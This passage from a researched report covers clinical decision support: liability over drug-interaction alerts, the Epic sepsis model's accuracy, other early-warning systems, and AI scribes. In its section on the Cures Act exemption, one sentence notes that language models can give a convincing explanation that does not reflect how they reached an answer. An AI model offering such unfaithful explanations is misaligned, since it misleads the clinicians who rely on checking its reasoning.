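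The doctrine fits drugs better than software. A doctor can read a warning about a drug's side effects and compare them with the patient's condition, but she cannot easily judge a software calculation she does not see, or notice that a warning is missing when she did not know to expect one.

Suppliers also protected themselves with "hold harmless" clauses, which made hospitals responsible for injuries involving the software even if staff had followed the supplier's instructions. Koppel and Kreda wrote that most contracts also barred hospitals from openly disclosing faults, even to other customers with the same product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 later limited the secrecy that suppliers of certified record systems could impose.

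The contracts were confidential, CAP Today noted, so it is hard to say how common the hold-harmless clauses were. Koppel told the magazine that settlements of lawsuits over medical software would be secret too. A writer on The Health Care Blog replied to critics that such clauses were only the supplier's opening offer. A large hospital might negotiate them away, but a small one would have less bargaining power.

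Because of these contracts, some bad alerts may come from suppliers' indifference rather than their fear of lawsuits. A patient can still sue the supplier, but the contract may require the hospital to pay. A supplier with that protection has less to fear from leaving out a warning and less reason to improve the ones it has. Jodi Daniel, an official at the federal office that funded the RAND work, wrote in *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* (2012) that contracts may reduce suppliers' need to solve alert fatigue.

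### Override logs as evidence

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor was negligent, and that the negligence harmed them. Negligence usually means giving worse care than an ordinary, careful doctor would. An override log can help prove negligence because it records that the software displayed a warning about the danger and the doctor went ahead anyway.

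Ridgely and Greenberg cite two Louisiana cases in which courts found that doctors fell below the standard of care by not considering warnings in a printed drug reference. A doctor who dismissed the same warning on screen would probably find the decision harder to defend.

But a log can also help the doctor. Where most alerts are wrong, even a doctor with perfect judgment will override most of them. A jury that sees a single override may think her reckless if it doesn't know how often the alerts are wrong. *Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2012) discusses how courts could use data on alert accuracy as evidence. Hospitals rarely have this data because someone must review charts to get it.

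### How many lawsuits there were

Ridgely and Greenberg searched American databases of jury verdicts and settlements for cases about drug interactions. Their first search returned 22 records, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. Wider searches, including for cases about decision support and electronic records, found no more interaction cases.

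The closest case involved a computerised testing system that treated a genuine high result as an error and did not report it, and the patient died. The researchers also searched appeal decisions, which set precedents for later cases, and found none about a drug interaction alert. They reported no lawsuit over an alert that a hospital or supplier had removed.

These searches cannot prove that trimming alerts is safe. Nobody knew how complete the databases were, and many hospitals did not yet have the software. Suppliers may also have removed so few warnings that there was little opportunity to sue over a removed one. But the small number of drug interaction cases of any kind is informative, because doctors had been prescribing dangerous combinations for decades.

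Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion from legal principles in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce alert fatigue*. They judged that suppliers could offer fewer, more carefully chosen warnings without a high risk of lawsuits against themselves, hospitals or doctors. Daniel hoped the finding of "very little actual liability" would make everyone less defensive.

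One famous case can make people fear lawsuits even when lawsuits are rare. In the 1980s, a young woman named Libby Zion died in a New York hospital, and her family's lawyers blamed a drug interaction. The verdict set no legal precedent, but the controversy led New York to limit trainee doctors' hours, and hospitals across the country changed their rules. A supplier's lawyer who remembers that case may not be reassured that the average risk of a lawsuit is low.

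### Other reasons hospitals kept bad alerts

Regulation also encouraged too many alerts. When the government wrote the rules for its subsidy in 2010, some people asked it to limit interaction checks to the most critical drugs. The government acknowledged alert fatigue but refused, saying that evaluating individual alerts was beyond the programme's scope. However, the rules did not require a long list of interactions, and a companion rule required certified software to let administrators adjust the alerts. Before the subsidy, doctors in one study were already overriding about 88 per cent of alerts.

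The ready-made rules that hospitals bought seem to explain more than fear of lawsuits does. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) attributed most overrides to alerts that did not consider the patient's situation. Fear of a lawsuit can explain why a database includes a warning about combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It explains less well why the alert ignores the patient's latest blood test, since showing the result would not require removing any warning. Somebody would have to write a better rule and connect it to the hospital's laboratory data, and few hospitals could do that themselves.

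Kesselheim also saw causes beyond the law. He told HealthExec that better alerts were "more a matter of culture", among both suppliers and doctors, than of technology.

Fear of lawsuits alone does not seem to explain how hospitals use decision support. Adam Wright and his colleagues found that decision support could have prevented 123 malpractice claims that cost one Boston health system more than $40 million. Yet few hospitals seemed to use the functions that would prevent the largest losses, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Test shows hospitals how CDS reduces malpractice losses*. If lawsuits were their main concern, hospitals would presumably have turned those functions on first.

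Some hospitals also shortened their alert lists despite the supposed legal danger. Stanford's children's hospital turned off most of its supplier's alerts before launch. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes another medical centre, where a panel lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts. Fear of liability therefore explains why suppliers' lists were long and difficult to change better than it explains why so many hospitals still used them years after certified software had to be adjustable.

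### Agreed lists and what became of them

Ridgely and Greenberg wanted medical associations to agree on a shorter list of important interactions. If doctors widely accepted the list, courts would probably treat it as part of the standard of care. The government could strengthen the list's standing by writing it into the subsidy rules or the certification standards. Congress could also create a "safe harbour" that stopped anyone from citing a doctor's choice of the shorter list as evidence of negligence. The researchers doubted this last step was justified, because they had found no sign that the list would increase anyone's risk.

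All ordering software in the Netherlands already used a national drug interaction database, and Dutch pharmacists shared legal responsibility for patients' care. PSNet reported that a federally supported panel in the United States chose 15 severe interactions that every record system should warn about. Some of these involve whole classes of drugs, so *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360 pairs of individual drugs on the list. A companion project, *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (2013), identified interactions that software could safely show without interrupting the doctor.

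The lists did not solve the problem. In 2016, several years after they were published, doctors at the ten organisations studied by Wright and colleagues still overrode 91 per cent of interaction alerts. A later expert group, in *Recommendations for selecting drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, called for a central organisation to develop and maintain a standard American list, which the country still lacked.

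Daniel had predicted this difficulty. Medical knowledge changes quickly, experts disagree, and somebody has to pay for the updates. Hoffman and Podgurski disliked a fixed list for a different reason. They wanted alerts to explain the risk, the evidence, any circumstances that reduced the danger and what the doctor could do. Such alerts would suit the warfarin case, where the right answer depends on the patient, but they would not reduce interruptions unless hospitals also removed weak alerts.

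### The exemption for advice that a doctor can check

Ridgely and Greenberg also considered having the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate decision support as a high-risk medical device. Suppliers would have to prove that their software was safe and effective before selling it. In return they would gain considerable legal protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of such devices blocks many claims under state law. Suppliers mostly opposed the idea because approval would be slow and expensive.

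Congress moved in the opposite direction. The Cures Act exempts decision support from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

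The last condition resembles a policy the FDA drafted in 1989, which exempted software from active oversight if "competent human intervention" came before any effect on a patient's health. By 1996 the agency was worried that programs were becoming too complicated for doctors to recognise significant errors.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the Act strictly, expecting exempt software to offer a doctor several options instead of a single answer. It relaxed this position in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Suppliers should still explain in plain language what information the program uses, how it reaches its advice and how well it has performed. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device, because the doctor has no time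 to review the reasoning.

The exemption encourages suppliers to show their reasons and leave the choice to the doctor. For drug alerts, this is clearly better than a warning that only names two drugs. A program that displayed the patient's blood test and the relevant guideline would help a doctor decide whether the danger was real.

But the condition concerns what a doctor can review, even if she never reviews it. The students in the Lyell experiment had a drug reference within reach and still trusted the software when it was wrong. Language models make the condition harder to interpret, because they can write a convincing explanation that does not describe how they reached their answer. A doctor can check whether the explanation is medically sound, but that takes time, and the supplier keeps its exemption whether or not she checks.

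The condition also helps suppliers in court. If a program is designed so that a doctor can check its advice, the supplier can argue that she should have caught the mistake. The supplier avoids federal review and keeps its best defence, the learned intermediary doctrine, but gives up the protection that full federal approval would bring.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Programs that read medical scans do not qualify for the exemption, but a radiologist usually still makes the final decision. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested how jurors might judge her in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a problem and faced a lawsuit. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown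 University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain case:

| What participants read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate for scans it had called clear | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Almost 75% |

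The radiologist missed the bleeding every time. She did almost 20 percentage points worse when the AI had found it than when nobody mentioned AI, but only about 6 points better when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein suggested that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that telling them about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it.

A radiologist has a reason to agree whenever the AI reports a problem, because she could lose a lawsuit if she disagrees and the AI is right. If she agrees with a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan or treatment but is unlikely to sue. Suppliers faced a similar choice with drug alerts, and they added warnings. Radiologists could likewise order more tests, which would undermine their role in rejecting the AI's false alarms.

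A follow-up experiment tested whether a different workflow would reduce the blame placed on a radiologist. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of participants blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53 per cent blamed one who looked twice.

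Looking twice may also catch more errors, but it takes time that hospitals hope AI will save. A hospital that required a second look at every scan to protect itself in court could lose some of the savings found in the Swedish breast-screening trial. AJMC (2026) noted that the study did not test whether a second look protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

The participants in these experiments read short descriptions and had nothing at stake. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many cases settle before trial. The differences between groups are therefore more useful than the percentages. The percentages may also change, as Bernstein said in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that public attitudes to AI were changing quickly along with the technology.

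Fear of liability can also make doctors reluctant to act on AI warnings. Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025), in *Aligning incentives*, describe an obstetrician whose software predicts that a patient will become depressed. If the clinic has nowhere to send the patient, the doctor may see the prediction mainly as a new legal risk. In other cases, a warning could protect doctors by revealing a problem they would have missed. Li and colleagues suggest building referrals and other follow-up actions into the software so that doctors can act on the warning.

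### Signing for an AI scribe's note

An AI scribe creates a different legal problem, because the doctor signs what it writes. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) describes the signature as the doctor's assurance that she has reviewed the note and vouches for it. Legal commentators compare her to a ship's captain, who is responsible for errors she could have caught. Suppliers typically use contracts to limit their own liability for mistakes in notes, much as suppliers of record systems did.

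Sarah Matt, a doctor on the magazine's advisory board, imagined a case two years from now in which a note describes something that the doctor and patient never discussed. The software's supplier may have gone out of business, but the doctor's signature would still be on the note. The doctor might not have chosen the software, since hospitals often make that decision.

As with drug alerts, people are worried about malpractice suits over AI scribes before any are publicly known. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reported in September that there were no public malpractice cases tied to the tools. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, cautioned that "that doesn't mean there are zero". The known lawsuits are about consent. Patients in California have filed proposed class actions against Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, alleging that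 the health systems recorded their visits without permission.

Hospitals may respond by asking doctors to confirm that they have read each note. Shryock reports that lawyers increasingly regard a one-click confirmation as weak evidence of a real review. A log of how long the note was open would be stronger evidence, but it could be used against a doctor who approved the note in three seconds. Like extra drug alerts, each extra confirmation would cost the hospital little and take the doctor a few seconds. Doctors may not reliably catch such errors, and a confirmation box does not help them do so.

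### Dividing responsibility for AI

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed sharing responsibility more widely. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA's issue brief gives doctors, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from AI when they do not control much of its development or use.

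The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability to others. Its argument is still reasonable, and Daniel proposed something similar for drug alerts in 2012: placing legal risk on whoever could best reduce it. A developer can test a program before selling it, and a hospital can decide where to use it and check how often it is wrong. A doctor can consider facts about her patient that the program lacks, but she cannot measure its error rate from the few cases she sees.

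If responsibility is divided so that developers are liable only for problems their programs miss, they will have a reason to flag more possible problems, and doctors will again have to deal with the false alarms. A fairer division would also hold developers and hospitals responsible for how often their warnings are wrong. Someone would then have to measure accuracy at each hospital and disclose it, which many contracts once discouraged. The AMA's brief has no legal force, so unless legislatures or courts adopt something like it, the division will depend largely on state malpractice law and on what hospitals can negotiate with their suppliers.

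## The Epic sepsis model and other predictive warnings

A drug interaction alert applies a rule that a pharmacist could look up. Other warnings come from statistical models that estimate a patient's risk of serious illness, and a doctor cannot tell from a single warning how accurate those estimates are. The best-known of these models predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. Researchers at one of them found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

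### How the model worked and why hospitals adopted it

About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 study, cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

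Epic developed its model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model gives fixed weights to items in the patient's record, including whether the patient is receiving antibiotics, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chose, the software can alert the staff.

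Hospitals had good reasons to turn on the Epic sepsis model. Federal agencies judged them partly on their sepsis care, and international guidelines strongly recommended screening for sepsis. Epic's record system was already in 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems, which could add the model without connecting another company's software. Federal regulation was also loose.

The University of Michigan's health system also had a licence for the model. Karandeep Singh, a doctor there, chaired a new committee to oversee machine learning. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic had told customers the model was highly accurate, but Singh found that nobody had independently checked this claim.

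### Why seven in eight alerts were false

Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues published their test in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. They reported the numbers of sepsis cases, missed cases and patients flagged, and the other numbers in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

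| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It correctly raised no alert in 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83 per cent. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent.

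The model had a specificity of 83 per cent, but there were 14 stays without sepsis for every stay with it. Wrongly flagging 17 per cent of the stays without sepsis produced over 6,000 false alerts. With that many false alerts, the model's positive predictive value would have been only 29 per cent even if it had caught every case of sepsis. The alerts did provide some information, since the chance of sepsis was 12 per cent after an alert and 6.6 per cent for patients in general.

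An alert is most useful if it identifies a patient whom doctors would otherwise treat too late. Only 183 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. That is one in every 38 patients flagged, counting false alarms. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to about 60 per cent of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. These figures imply that roughly 870 patients with sepsis received antibiotics late or not at all, and that the model flagged about a fifth of them.

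Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan team found. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Singh traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

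*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary published in October 2026, cites another evaluation that shows how much this timing matters. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases overall, but in only 63 per cent when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 per cent when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics gains little from a warning that depends partly on that order.

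### Epic's defence

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would give doctors and ward nurses fewer false alarms. It also said hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, and that the alerts would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

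The point about the 183 patients is fair. If a nurse needed five minutes to assess each flagged patient, finding each late-treated case would take her about three hours. A hospital might well accept that for a disease as deadly as sepsis, provided it had a nurse to spare and a quick assessment was enough to recognise the case.

The argument about thresholds is weaker. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67 per cent of cases it already missed. The AUC also measures performance across all thresholds, so a poor AUC cannot result from choosing the wrong one. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That reduction could have had other causes, such as a wider campaign against sepsis.

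The Michigan result also did not hold at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 study, reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In a small randomised trial at one centre, patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used Epic's score. A model that is inaccurate on average can still help where it works better and staff respond well.

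### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and failing organs.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large outside test of the updated model. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the cases in the analysis.

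| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7 to 14 per cent of those it flagged had sepsis. When the new version was right, it typically alerted staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. That is an improvement on the old version, which depended heavily on those orders.

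Most of the patients the model flagged still did not have sepsis. Its AUC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues think the model works better for infections that begin before patients reach hospital. Michigan and Oregon had more complex patients, who often developed sepsis later in their stay.

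The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a complete blood count result. The model needs this routine laboratory test to give a reliable score in that hour. These patients were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have flagged only about 42 per cent of all cases there. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

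### Warnings followed by fewer deaths

Other warning systems have been followed by lower death rates, but researchers tested them in very different ways. Three of the four systems in this table are meant to detect sepsis. The fourth, the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente uses in northern California, is meant to detect any sign that a patient is getting worse.

| System | Where | Who received the alert | Comparison | Result |
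|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Five American hospitals | Clinicians treating the patient | Flagged sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, and those without a prompt confirmation | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation |
| COMPOSER | Two emergency departments in San Diego | Nurses | Deaths after launch, and a forecast based on earlier data | Deaths 1.9 points lower than forecast |
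| SCREEN | 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals | Nurses and doctors | Wards with alerts, and wards still waiting for them in random order | Significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days |
| Advance Alert Monitor | 21 Kaiser hospitals | Nurses at a remote centre | Patients with the system in place, and patients without it | 15.8% died within 30 days of an alert, against 20.4% |

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* reports that Roy Adams and his colleagues analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The difference in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, among patients the system also marked as high risk.

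But every patient in that comparison had the software. The study found that patients did better when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert, which could have several explanations. Clinicians may have confirmed the most obvious cases quickly, and those may have been easier to treat. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly probably does other things promptly too. Adams's team adjusted for differences between patients, but it is hard to adjust for how busy a ward was or how puzzling a case looked. Medical Xpress (2022) noted that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells early-warning software.

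The COMPOSER study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), did compare periods with and without the software. It followed 6,217 sepsis patients, 5,065 before the launch and 1,152 in the five months after it. One of the researchers was Christopher Longhurst, who had earlier led the launch of ordering software at Stanford's children's hospital. After the launch, 9.5 per cent of patients died, compared with a forecast of 11.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9.8 to 13.0), a difference of 22 deaths.

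Much of that benefit depends on the forecast. The death rate was 10.3 per cent before the launch and fell by only 0.8 points afterwards. The other 1.1 points come from the researchers' estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. They adjusted that estimate for the season and for how ill the patients were, but a different forecast would give a different benefit. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The study also did not examine patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

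*Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in Britain's National Health Service, found that the odds of death were 5 to 12 per cent lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had begun earlier, the reduction remained significant in two of the three groups that had introduced screening. In the third, the earlier trend may explain the apparent benefit.

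SCREEN had the strongest design of the four because it introduced alerts to wards in random order. A trial like this could have settled the argument over order entry in Pittsburgh. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran on all 45 wards from the start with its alerts hidden, and the researchers turned on the alerts in five more wards every two months. They could then compare patients who met the same criteria but differed in whether staff saw a warning. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) summarises the result as significantly lower mortality than with no screening.

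The trial began in October 2019, and the protocol planned for 20 months, with alerts on some wards for the last 18, so the schedule overlapped with the pandemic. More wards had alerts in the later months, when hospitals were also treating different patients, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the change in patients. Even so, introducing the alerts to wards in random order makes it much less likely that the better wards got them first.

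SCREEN also used the simplest software, a score based on three bedside observations (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) without machine learning. The trial compared this score with no screening, so it cannot show whether a more sophisticated model would have saved more patients.

### Timing, recipients and what they could do

After feedback from clinicians, the designers of TREWS made its sepsis alert wait for a sign of organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the system's 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those. Older alerts with simpler criteria had been right less than 20 per cent of the time at other hospitals. Waiting gives doctors somewhat less warning, but a sign of organ damage gives them a reason to act immediately. By contrast, the October commentary reported that staff at one major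 health system using Epic's model acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023.

COMPOSER reduced false alarms by labeling a patient "indeterminate" and giving no warning when the patient's data looked too unlike the cases it was trained on. The two San Diego departments received 235 alerts a month, fewer than two for each nurse. The researchers sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and never see an alert that appears only in an open chart.

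For more than half of the alerts, the San Diego nurses answered that they would notify a doctor immediately. Those patients received antibiotics sooner. In one example from the researchers' model, an 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse gave that answer, and 14.5 hours if she answered that she suspected no infection. Some of that gap must reflect the nurse's judgement, since patients who do not seem infected usually wait longer for antibiotics. But the system was designed to use that judgement, so that a nurse could stop a false alarm before it reached the doctor.

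Kaiser Permanente had specially trained nurses outside the hospital check the alerts. According to Kaiser, these nurses read the patient's record and, if necessary, contact a rapid response team on the unit, which examines the patient and works out a plan with the doctor. False alarms still take time, but the remote nurses deal with them so that ward staff aren't interrupted. After adjustment for other differences, deaths were 16 per cent lower with the system.

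An accurate score can help patients only if staff use it. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning score at Duke University's hospitals that seemed to predict well but did not change deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care. Nurses ignored its alerts 86 per cent of the time. They said they did not understand the score or know what to do about it, and that alerts they rejected kept returning for the same patient. At its main hospital, Duke replaced the score with a red, yellow or green rating, shown only at shift changes and aimed mainly at the charge nurses who run each unit. Charge nurses can use the rating to decide which patients need the most attention, but if a patient gets worse at noon, the rating may not be updated until evening.

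Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly change, and they record their concerns in comments that doctors rarely read. CONCERN, software developed by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, looks for patterns in nurses' records that suggest concern and shows the resulting risk to the whole team (*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*). *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out a trial that randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. The outcomes included deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay and unexpected transfers to intensive care. Transfers are hard to interpret, because a good warning might increase them by getting patients to intensive care sooner.

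Like Epic's first model, CONCERN learns from what clinicians do. But it can alert doctors to a nurse's suspicion they have not heard about, whereas Epic's model could alert them to a suspicion they had already acted on. Because CONCERN depends on nurses writing their own records, automating those records might weaken its warnings.

None of these studies tested timing, recipient and response separately, and the programs also differed in accuracy and in the hospitals that used them. Still, randomised trials elsewhere suggest that how a prediction is delivered and acted on affects results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI. Results for the 15 predictive and decision-support programs were mixed, and depended on how well each program fitted into clinicians' work.

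### Who checks a model after launch

Epic's first model had been in use for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and the large test of its successor came more than three years after the successor's release. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Hospitals can be slow to replace a model even when its weaknesses are public and the supplier offers a better one.

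Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, citing a 2025 national survey by Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein, Jordan Everson and others. A supplier's figures are a poor substitute for a local test because sepsis rates can differ widely between sites. Sepsis was more than three times as common among patients in Oregon as at MetroHealth.

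There is less evidence about continuing checks. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live is too strong, because some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention, and 12 studies are a small sample. Yesil also does not name the review, which makes the claim hard to check.

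A hospital cannot take FDA clearance of an AI device as proof that patients will benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Some devices may have useful evidence outside the registries and journals that Lunde searched.

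Checking a model in use is also technically difficult, because its alerts change the data. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics for a patient who would have recovered without them. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so the false alarm could count as a correct prediction. Conversely, if early treatment prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful warning will be counted as a false alarm.

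Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model launched, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients. A hospital that has not yet turned on a model can still record its scores for a few months without showing them to staff. It can then count how many patients the model would have flagged, how many had sepsis, and how many of those the doctors had already begun to treat.

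## AI scribes, time saved and higher bills

At five American academic centres, clinicians who received an AI scribe to draft their notes spent about 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record for every eight hours of appointments. At another hospital network, scribes appeared to raise doctors' billed work by about a fifth. Insurers argue that AI tools for notes and billing are raising their costs without changing patients' care, and hospitals dispute this.

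### From speech to a signed note

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how a scribe made by Abridge works. The doctor starts a recording on her phone and talks to the patient as usual. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then uses the transcript and earlier notes and diagnoses to write a note with sections for the patient's history, the examination and the plan.

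Next, the software compares the draft with the transcript and flags statements that the conversation does not support. It grades each one by how weak the support is and how much harm the statement could do. A correction program then rewrites the statement, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's own tests, the software detected 97 per cent of unsupported statements.

The doctor sees the draft beside the transcript. She can highlight any phrase to find the part of the conversation it came from. She can also edit the draft and sign it. The network in the study kept recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, after which nobody could compare a note with the conversation.

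Most of these checks start from the transcript. If the speech recognition gets a drug's name wrong, the draft will match the transcript, and neither the automatic check nor the highlighting will reveal the mistake. The barcode scan in San Francisco had the same weakness, because it compared the tablets with an order that was already wrong. Highlighting also does little to catch omissions, since the doctor can only highlight what the draft contains. To notice that the draft left out a patient's chest pain, she has to remember it or reread the transcript.

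### Time saved at five centres

Rotenstein and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025 with 6,772 who did not.

Clinicians with AI scribes spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of appointments, a reduction of 10 per cent. Their total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7), or 3 per cent. A doctor with 33 hours of appointments a week would save almost an hour. The 13.4-minute saving is about half of the 28 minutes that Wisconsin doctors' time in the record grew by between 2019 and 2023.

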